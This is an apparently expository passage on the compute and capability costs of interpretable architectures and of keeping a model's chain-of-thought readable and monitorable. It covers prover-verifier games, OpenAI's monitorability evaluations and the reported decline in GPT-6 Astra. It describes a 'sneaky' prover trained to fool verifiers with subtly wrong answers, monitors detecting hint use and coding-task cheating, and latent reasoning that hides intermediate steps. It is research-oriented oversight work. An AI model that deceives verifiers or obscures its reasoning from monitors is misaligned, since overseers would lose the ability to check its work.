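An interpretable model with 1.3 billion parameters reportedly takes 8 to 14 times as much computing time to train as a dense model. The lower figure matches the results for that size. Using three levels would take 1.55 times as long per token, which raises the total to about 10 times that of a dense model if the interpretable model needs no extra text. The upper figure fits the results for the smaller model better. This multiple seems to fall as the model grows, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

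The comparison may also understate how much extra compute the ParityTransformer needs. Developers often use a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 26 billion tokens for 1.3 billion parameters, but the dense model was trained on only 3 billion. A smaller dense model trained for longer could probably have reached the same performance with less compute, and the ParityTransformer's extra compute would be larger relative to that model.

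For the same reason, the experiment can't rule out a limit on what the ParityTransformer can learn. The researchers say that the bottleneck imposes "no obvious ceiling" on capability, but they matched it against a dense model that had seen less than a sixth as much text. Training both models on 20 billion tokens would better show whether the ParityTransformer ever catches up.

Most of the extra cost is in training, because the model needs much more text to learn from. If the slowdown is about the same in use as in training, serving the model would cost perhaps 20% to 50% more per token. Serving a weight-sparse model would cost at least a hundred times more for as long as people used it.

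### Naming the concepts before the output

Neither of these designs specifies which concepts the network should use. The company Guide Labs does specify them in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens, as they report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Most language models write one token at a time, but Steerling-8B fills in blocks of hidden tokens and can fill in several tokens at once.

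The training text had to be labelled before training. The researchers had an existing AI model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the roughly 500 million resulting tags into about 33,000 concepts. These include subjects, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and styles, such as sarcasm. A smaller model then labelled all the training text with these concepts.

To check that the names made sense, people looked at the words most typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72. The automatic names suit the words they stand for, at least in the rated sample, but the ratings don't show whether the model uses each concept in the way its name suggests.

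Inside the model, a concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output layer. It is a relative of the concept bottlenecks for birds and X-rays, but it doesn't limit the model to concepts on the list. If $h$ is the list of numbers that the transformer has produced for a token, the module splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known part, $\hat{k}$, is a sum of named concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. The unknown part, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum of concepts the model learned without labels, and the module has room for many more of these than of the named ones. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the two sums don't capture.

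Since the output layer only multiplies and adds, each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. Suppose that for the word "goal", the concept "football" adds 4 points to the score and "formal tone" subtracts 0.3, so the known part contributes 3.7. If the unknown part adds 2 and the remainder adds 0.3, the total is 6. A user can then see that "football" contributed most to the score, and could turn that concept down to make the model talk about something else.

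The remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original $h$. Unless something removes part of the sum, the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the module. The restriction comes from training, where the researchers randomly drop some of the remainder. They also penalise the model when the unknown part reconstructs its share badly, when the model detects the wrong named concepts, and when the named and unknown parts repeat the same information. This encourages the model to put information where people can see it without preventing it from using anything else, which is a good reason to expect little loss of capability.

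It also means that the module explains fairly little. If somebody asks Steerling-8B to multiply 17 by 23, the module might show that a concept like "arithmetic" favoured digits over words, but it wouldn't show how the model worked out 391. The calculation happens in the transformer layers before the module, and these are as opaque as those of other transformers. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

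Their measure of how much the concepts explain is also easy to misread. It adds up the sizes of the known and unknown contributions and divides them by the total including the remainder:

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

For the word "goal" this gives 5.7 out of 6, or 95%. But if the known part had contributed only 0.2 points and the unknown part 5.5, the result would still be 95%, even though almost none of the score would come from named concepts. Steerling-8B gets about 88% on this measure, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether named concepts account for most of its predictions or very few of them. Some of the unlabelled concepts may be familiar ones missing from the list, but any concept that people don't have would also be unlabelled.

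### Whether the cost stays fixed

Madsen and colleagues claim that the module introduces "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". If that is right, the largest models would lose almost nothing by being interpretable in this way, so the evidence deserves a close look.

The researchers trained two types of model, ordinary ones that write one token at a time and ones that fill in blocks, each with and without the module. They used four computing budgets for each, the largest about a thousand times the smallest, and tried several model sizes at each budget. They fitted curves to the best results. In the simplest curve, the loss is proportional to the amount of computing raised to a power. A more negative power means that the model improves faster as the amount of computing increases.

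| Type of model | Power without the module | Power with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one token at a time | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Fills in blocks | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The gap between these curves changes with the amount of compute. For models that write one token at a time, a thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss by about 34% without the module and about 38% with it, so the interpretable model would keep gaining on the ordinary one and eventually overtake it.

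A second set of curves has the same oddity. With unlimited size and data, the ordinary model's loss would approach an estimated 1.86 nats, and the interpretable model's 1.19. It is hard to see why dividing the same numbers into three parts would improve text prediction so much. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a range of about 0.5 to 1.6 nats for the interpretable model.

The probable cause is the concept list, which has 33,000 entries however small the model is. In a model whose transformer has 10 million parameters, the module makes up about 89% of the total, compared with only 4% in Steerling-8B. The small model therefore does badly for its size. Larger models don't have this handicap, so the curve shows rapid improvement as models grow. The researchers point out this distortion and say that the true trend is probably less steep. The distortion also makes it difficult to say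 whether the gap will grow, shrink or stay the same for large models.

They did test their curves on Steerling-8B. From the small models they predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is much closer than the simplest curve's prediction of 2.25. The test is less impressive as a measure of how much the interpretability module hurts performance. On their fitted slopes, a difference of 0.11 nats is equivalent to about a doubling of the computing budget, so a penalty of that size could easily go unnoticed. The forecast is also only for the interpretable model, not for the same model without the module.

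Training a second Steerling-8B on the same text without the module would show how the module affects capability. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' open models of similar size. It came within about 10% of their average score on standard tests, although those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This is good evidence that the module doesn't severely reduce capability. But the models also differ in their training text and in how they generate text, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect.

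The module adds little computing. Labelling the text takes additional computing, but the model that did most of it has only 0.6 billion parameters. By a rough calculation, running it over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2% of the computing used to train Steerling-8B. The researchers expect the module's share of the parameters to fall below 1% in the largest models, which assumes that 33,000 concepts will still be enough. A model that learns far more than Steerling-8B might need a much longer list of concepts, or it might encode more of what it learns in the unknown part.

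They also report that readability improves with scale. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately, kept the known and unknown parts more separate, and left less to the remainder. An AI judge also rated the words a concept makes more likely as a better match for its name. Steerling-8B did slightly worse than the trend predicted on the last two measures, and the judge scored it 3.77 out of 5 instead of the predicted 3.87. Training directly rewards all of these except the match between words and names, so one would expect some improvement from a larger model that is better at everything it learns. None of them measures how well people understand the computation in the earlier layers.

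These results all come from a company whose business is interpretable models, so outside tests would be useful, particularly of the claim about fixed cost. The company's interest alone is no reason to dismiss the results, and its researchers do publish numbers unfavorable to their claims, including the range of uncertainty on their curves.

### Why the costs differ so widely

| Design | What people can read | How its designers measured readability | Largest model | Cost |
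|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer, from Gao and colleagues | The connections that carry out a simple task | Size of the smallest circuit that does the task | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing, in training and in use |
| ParityTransformer, from Mack and colleagues | The features that each MLP receives | Edits needed to change an answer, and tests designed for sparse autoencoders | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times the computing in training |
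| Steerling-8B, from Madsen and colleagues | How much each concept adds to a token's score | Accuracy of concept detection, share of the score outside the remainder, and an AI judge | 8 billion parameters | 4% of the parameters, and an effect on loss that they call small and fixed |

The designs that expose more of their computation cost more to train. OpenAI's method restricts every connection in the network. The ParityTransformer restricts what the MLPs receive, but not their weights or the attention layers. Steerling-8B only sorts the result of a finished computation into parts. We would expect this pattern if readability raises training costs, but three designs from three teams are weak evidence that it does. The teams used different text and different measures of readability, so the table can't show how much it would cost to make one design as readable as another.

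Part of OpenAI's figure also has more to do with chips than with interpretability. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, these units spend almost all their time multiplying by zero. A chip's general-purpose units can skip the zeros, but on Nvidia's H100, a common chip, they are about 16 times slower. Skipping zeros is even harder during training, because the computer has to calculate the effect of changing every weight, including those at zero, before selecting which ones to keep.

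Better software would help, and so would a training method that wastes fewer neurons, since many now never become active. But Gao and colleagues think that weight-sparse models can't catch up even on chips designed for them. A chip that handles scattered weights needs extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

Restricting a network to a few features at a time, or a few connections per neuron, also keeps it from exploiting superposition as fully as a dense network does, so it needs more neurons or more training to reach the same loss. The ParityTransformer has few of the problems with chips because its designers chose a dictionary that chips can handle quickly. At 1.3 billion parameters, it takes only 22% to 55% longer to train on each token. The fact that it needs 6.7 times as much text is therefore probably closer to an inherent effect of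 making a model interpretable, though better training might reduce that as well.

Steerling-8B avoids nearly all of this because its output layer can still use everything the transformer has produced. Superposition can continue in the earlier layers. A developer who only needs to know which subjects influenced an answer, or to reduce the influence of one of them, can probably do that with very little loss of capability. The module's small effect on capability is almost no evidence of how much would be lost by making the rest of the network readable.

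If an interpretable model needs more computing to train, a developer with a fixed budget will end up with a less accurate model. On the trend that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary models, using a tenth as much computing raises the loss by about 15%, and using a thousandth raises it by about 50%. Needing ten times as much computing would therefore put a developer behind rivals with the same budget but still leave a useful model, while needing a thousand times as much would set the developer back several generations. These percentages come from small models, and the trend may change for larger ones.

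Newer designs try to make only the most interesting parts sparse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that one of the models they examined, Drori's, which has a sparse core and a dense output layer, gives up less performance than a fully sparse model. The output layer may have a fairly simple job, so leaving it dense may hide little about how the model works. The survey by Barez and colleagues includes other approaches to interpretability by design, such as attention-sparse training, which limits how many tokens a model can draw on at once. If this works at scale, it could make readable the part of the transformer that the ParityTransformer leaves out, though developers would then have to accept the drawbacks of both restrictions.

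## What it costs to keep a model's written reasoning readable

A developer can also leave a network's internals as they are, rather than making them readable as in a weight-sparse transformer, and require only that people can follow what the network writes. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text doesn't show how the network's billions of weights produced each word, but it may show the model's intermediate results in a language people already know.

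A transformer's architecture gives some reason to expect this. While the model computes one token, information passes only from the first layer towards the last. A result in the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes a token, which then enters as new input. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out therefore has to pass through the text.

### Readable text and faithful text

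A model's written reasoning is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Reasoning can be easy to follow without being faithful. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 23 and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 3 = 51, and that the total is 391. Each step is easy to check, but the network might have memorised 391 and added the working only because its training text usually includes some.

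Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rate reasoning on two scales. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer. A language model did the rating, and several leading models of the time scored high. The multiplication above would also score high, whether or not the network used those steps, so high scores don't establish that reasoning is faithful.

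To test faithfulness, researchers can change something in the input and check whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, they might add a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favours answer C. If the note makes the model choose C but the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the reasoning has left out a cause. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the model might have chosen C anyway. Researchers also need to know how often the model chooses C without the note, or they will wrongly count the reasoning as unfaithful for omitting something that had no effect.

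### A reward for keeping to one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the model's written reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. If the reward depends mainly on the final answer, training does little to keep the reasoning in one language.

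For the next model, R1, DeepSeek started again from the same base model. It first trained the model on examples of reasoning, including output from R1-Zero that people had filtered and corrected. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.

DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports. The reward kept the language stable, whereas without it the reasoning drifted further into mixed languages as training went on. The model trained with the reward did about as well on a mathematics test and slightly worse on a coding test. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer output they can read.

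This loss of accuracy is small, but it comes from one experiment on one fairly small model. The standard of readability is also low, since a paragraph can be entirely in English and still make no sense. Preparing the examples and training R1 took about 46,000 hours of chip time, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. The 46,000 hours are a rough upper limit on the computing time spent on readability, because much of that work went into making R1 more useful on general tasks.

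### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a more demanding standard in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems to test whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

When researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to school arithmetic problems, its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions got longer and solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. School arithmetic involves no concepts that people lack, so the pursuit of accuracy, rather than unfamiliar ideas, made the text harder to understand.

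Their remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

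The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again. In a later round, one problem was to split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet between two flatmates, with each gallon of paint covering 400 square feet and costing $50. The sneaky solution gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which meant four gallons instead of three. The rest of the working followed correctly, so each flatmate's share came to $100 instead of $75.

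The researchers then had 75 people judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. They excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left almost 16,000 judgements. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, but its accuracy rose only half as much as the other model's. If the model trained only for correctness had gone from 60% to 90%, for instance, the helpful prover would have reached 75%. Kirchner and colleagues call the missing half of the gain a legibility tax.

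The verifier had to be smaller than the prover, but only within limits. When it was a tenth of the size that worked, training became unstable and the solutions were both poor and hard to read. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but people struggled with them. The researchers say better tuning might have changed these results. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over successive training rounds. That finding comes from a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

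The size of the accuracy loss may also be specific to this set-up. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of easy problems with known answers, and they required the model to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. People usually work out a hard problem on scrap paper before writing a clean proof. The researchers suggest training a second model to turn the working into a proof, which might reduce or remove the loss.

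*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model only to solve problems, then trains a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. The solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, though the method has not yet been tested with people. If the result holds up, people can have checkable answers with almost no loss of accuracy. But the rewritten solution is a justification in Freiesleben and König's sense, a good reason for the answer rather than the model's actual reason. That is enough to confirm a sum, but people who want to know what else influenced the model would still have to read its original working.

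### Longer reasoning from a smaller model

The original working is what OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is about. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor, which may be another AI system, can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint or cheated on a coding task. The researchers built 13 evaluations and scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

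$$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of clean cases cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work.

Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But monitoring scores were very low on one set of questions about flattering the user. Reasoning can help a monitor without being perfectly faithful, because the monitor needs only enough information to make the right prediction.

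To measure this tradeoff, OpenAI trained a family of models, using about a hundred times as much pretraining compute for the largest as for the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same math, science and coding problems. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they did equally well on standard tests. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger network does more computation per token, so it can do more of the work before any text appears.

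The price is extra computing every time someone uses the model. The computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the small model had a tenth of the parameters but wrote 30 times as many tokens, it would need about three times the computing to give an equally good answer. (These figures are invented, and the real multiple depends on which two models a developer compares.)

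A developer could instead use that additional computing to let the larger model reason for longer, which would usually produce slightly better answers that are harder to monitor. OpenAI calls both the additional computing and the small loss of capability from choosing a smaller model a "monitorability tax". The comparison doesn't include the time users spend waiting. The researchers also trained only one model of each size, and the medium one didn't fit the trend well, so the exact tradeoff is uncertain.

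Developers may be able to avoid generating long reasoning for every request. OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions about their answers, such as whether they had actually used a hint. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and developers would need to do it only for answers that deserve a closer look. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question was more useful to the monitor than its reply. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

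### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers want models to reason without words. Normally, a model turns the last layer's list of numbers, or vector, into a choice of one token and then reads that token back in. Coconut, a method from Shibo Hao and colleagues, skips the choice and feeds the vector straight back. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), if $h_t$ is the last layer's vector at step $t$, the next input is

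$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or applies an adjustment learned in training. After a set number of such steps, the model goes back to writing words and gives its answer.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has room for almost 33,000. Written reasoning also commits the model to one next step at a time. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a vector could in principle hold several possible next steps at once, so a model looking for a route through a maze might follow a few paths together instead of writing down one that turns out to be wrong. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) treats this parallel search as a hypothesis. A more certain benefit of reasoning in vectors is that the model takes fewer steps, which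 saves time and computing.

Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compare Coconut with written reasoning. The two tasks were school arithmetic and a logic puzzle in which the model has to find a chain of links between made-up categories.

| Task | Written reasoning: accuracy | Coconut: accuracy | Written reasoning: steps | Coconut: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 43% | 34% | 25 | 8 |
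| Logic puzzle | 77.5% | 97% | 49 | 14 |

Vectors helped with the puzzle, where the model has to search, but not with the arithmetic, where it has to carry out exact steps in order. This fits a theoretical result, described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), that high certainty helps a model execute steps precisely but makes it explore less. But the loss on arithmetic isn't inevitable. CODI, a later method that trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors, reportedly matched written reasoning on the same kind of problem, also with GPT-2.

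So a rule that models must reason in words would have lowered GPT-2's score on one puzzle by about 20 points and required roughly three times as many steps on both tasks. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and each version was trained for a single task, so this is weak evidence about how such a rule would affect a leading model. It's also unclear how much the vectors themselves contribute. *The Weight of Silence* argues that in a chess model the trained weights matter more than the vectors fed back, although many researchers treat those vectors as a scratchpad.

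A model's reasoning is harder to read when it uses vectors instead of written steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) says that earlier methods of this kind offer "limited interfaces for inspecting intermediate states". Researchers could still study the vectors with the tools they use on other internal activity, but reading a network's internals is harder than reading text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) mentions that written reasoning may be unfaithful, which is one motive for moving away from it. Losing the text matters less if it is unfaithful, but OpenAI's monitors got a lot of useful information from imperfect text. Some hybrid methods mix vectors with written steps to keep some of the advantages of each.

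### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that training at that scale didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra with a system card that reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes the card's finding that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, but the gap at equal lengths means that brevity can't fully explain the decrease.

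The cause is uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) cites a claim by the news site The Information that OpenAI had partly developed Astra with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that report "confused", and nobody has confirmed it. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that keeping its models monitorable is a core goal of its research.

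Astra is more capable and harder to monitor than its predecessors, but this doesn't show how much capability OpenAI would have lost by keeping Astra's reasoning as easy to monitor as Sol's. Measuring the loss would require a second version of Astra, trained with the same resources but with reasoning as easy to monitor as Sol's. Monitoring may also have become less reliable since then, as thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it was in some tests of the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

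According to Inc. Russia, a later OpenAI study of the models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer systems can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed steps. The study attributes this change partly to growing capability, but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing. A company could reverse some of those choices by paying for longer reasoning across millions of requests.

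## Whether stronger networks have stranger concepts

A model that writes down less of its reasoning may still be thinking in ordinary concepts, so whether concepts get stranger as networks improve is a separate question. The best-known guess is a curve that Chris Olah drew for a talk in about 2017, which evhub popularized in a 2019 account of Olah's views.

### Olah's curve

The curve plots how easy a network is to interpret against how strong it is. It starts high, because people can understand very simple models such as a linear regression, and then falls. Olah thought it falls because middling networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Stronger networks can express those concepts, so the curve rises again until about human-level performance. Past that point, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, so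 the curve falls again.

A weak network might recognise dogs by a jumble of brown patches and grassy backgrounds. A better one might detect ears and snouts. A superhuman one might use a ratio of bone lengths that separates two breeds perfectly and that no breeder has noticed. People could learn the ratio from a short description, but the jumble has no short description in anybody's terms. Most tests only measure whether people understand a network's parts, so we can't tell from a bad result whether its concepts are confused, like the jumble, or unfamiliar, like the ratio.

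In the discussion under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* (2022), Olah called the curve a vague intuition and said people shouldn't take it too seriously. His observations were unsystematic and all came from image models. He found that a network with no hidden layer that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Larger digit networks are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet (2012) is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 (2014) is clearer still. None of these is far beyond human level, so he had no observations of the second fall, where the alien concepts are supposed to appear.

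He listed other explanations for the rise. Small data sets encourage networks to memorise examples, which seems to make features harder to read, so the clearer networks may have had harder data. Or the later networks may have less superposition. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect a second fall.

Language models may not follow the curve even at the start. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret and large ones harder, whereas tiny image networks are very hard. Olah thought superposition was the main obstacle in language models, because each of their features tends to be active on very few texts, so features can overlap with little interference. One commenter suggested that the curve might still describe how much capability people understand in total. Someone who understands 90% of a model with ten abilities understands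 nine of them, but someone who understands 5% of a model with 10,000 abilities understands 500.

Daniel Filan, reviewing evhub's post, thought even the image evidence was weak. Researchers often judge what a neuron represents by generating an image that activates it strongly, but if they search widely enough, the image is bizarre and looks like nothing in particular.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

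On Olah's curve, alien concepts appear after human-level performance. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found candidates for such concepts in ordinary image classifiers. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. They argued that the network is often responding to real patterns that help it classify normal photographs, whereas many researchers had regarded these errors as malfunctions.

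Their definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an adversary has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

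$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

To find out whether non-robust features are worth anything by themselves, the researchers built a training set in which only those features pointed to the right answer:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
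2. Alter the pixels very slightly until a trained network classifies the photograph as a cat. To a person, it still shows a dog.
3. Label it "cat" and put it in the new training set.
4. After doing this for every photograph, train a new network on the set and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the pictures in the new training set look mislabelled. Yet the network trained on them correctly classified about 63% of the normal test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing gets 10% right, and ordinary training gets about 95%. In a harder version, the researchers chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every picture of a dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network trained on this version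 still got about 44% right.

The journal *Distill* published several replies. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some of these errors are malfunctions, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, or blind spots in one set of weights, and argues for separating them from cases that exploit non-robust features. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features had leaked into the altered images in the random version of the experiment, which may account for part of the 63%, but that the fixed-rule version had much less leakage. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn a fair amount from another network's mistakes on unaltered images, and suggested that the experiment copies knowledge from one network to another. That may be right, but the knowledge still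 has to reach the second network through patterns in the pixels that people don't notice.

These patterns are real and useful. Their brittleness doesn't imply that humans can't understand them, although the paper calls them "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". A feature is non-robust if an adversary can easily disturb it, whether or not anyone understands it. Forensic analysts can date some recordings by the faint hum of mains electricity, which is easy to understand even though most listeners never notice it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human once at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. By that definition, a non-robust feature could become a human concept once somebody worked out what it was. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

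These features also affect whether a network can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. Training a network to resist adversarial changes discourages it from using non-robust features, but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs by several points. Ilyas and colleagues warn that if people explain a network after training and adjust the explanation to look meaningful to humans, they may hide patterns the network uses, so explanations that are both faithful and readable require changing the training itself.

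The timing doesn't fit Olah's curve very well, because CIFAR-10 classifiers already use patterns that people overlook, and they are not superhuman in any interesting sense. This kind of strangeness seems to arise because networks, weak or strong, use whatever predicts the label.

### Comparisons with people and brains

A better test of the curve is to compare networks of different strengths with people. For some years neuroscientists found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that primates use for the same task. Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, found that this relationship had reversed. In three experiments with recordings from monkeys, the newest and most accurate networks predicted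 this activity less well than older ones. The recordings also indicated which parts of a picture the neurons responded to, and the more accurate networks relied on different parts.

A follow-up from members of the same group, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), reports that agreement with primate vision has levelled off on three benchmarks, and in some cases fallen, as networks have reached or passed human accuracy. This result comes closest to directly supporting Olah's second fall, because agreement rose while networks were worse than people and stopped rising about where he expected.

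But Linsley and colleagues also found that they could undo the divergence by adding a training term that rewards a network for relying on the parts of an image that people find important. The resulting networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better without losing accuracy on the standard test. If that holds generally, the strange strategies are only a product of how networks are usually trained, and an equally good network could work more like a primate. The argument from ungraspable concepts needs more than the existence of strange strategies, because its first premise is that no substitute performs as well.

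In other comparisons, larger networks resembled people more than smaller ones did, or about as much. One test uses pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People go by the shape about 96% of the time, while most networks do so only 20% to 30% of the time. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that their image model with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time, much closer to people than its smaller predecessors. In the same year Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with people on choosing the odd one out of three pictures. Making the networks larger had almost no effect on how often they agreed with people, but changing the training data or the training objective mattered much more.

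These results are hard to combine into a single trend. The monkey recordings cover responses to images by neurons in one part of the brain, and the shape test measures only one tendency. Most of the networks differed in training data and objectives as well as size, so perhaps we can't say whether stronger networks see more like us without specifying how they became stronger.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understand single units (neurons or their equivalents). They showed participants some images that strongly activated a unit and some that hardly did, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should get this right, while guessing would be right half the time. They collected more than 120,000 answers about 767 units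 in nine networks.

Neither larger networks nor larger data sets made the units easier to understand, and units in the most recent networks seemed harder to understand than those in older ones. None of the nine networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which is at the top of Olah's list. Olah may be right that it was clearer than AlexNet, but the improvement did not continue in later networks.

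The experiment measures how neatly concepts line up with units. A network with more superposition would do badly on it even if all its concepts were simple and familiar, so the result doesn't show that newer networks have stranger concepts.

### Whether networks converge

Some researchers expect networks' concepts to become less strange as the networks improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they improve because they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. Similarly, a photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" are both partial records of one event, so a good vision network and a good language model should represent them similarly. One reason they give is that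 there are far fewer ways to do a thousand tasks at once than to do a single task, which leaves capable networks less room to differ.

Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using about 1,000 captioned pictures. The vision networks processed the pictures and the language models processed the captions. For each item, the researchers listed the ten others, or "neighbours", that a vision network and a language model each treated as most similar, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision networks. The best-matched pair shared an average of about 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and full agreement was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

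The trend may also be partly an artifact of how similarity is measured. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 layer pairs, and two with 50 layers give 2,500. The best of 2,500 noisy scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144 even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling, so that one network's representation of "dog" might be paired with the other's representation of "teapot". They repeated this many times and counted only the agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs produced.

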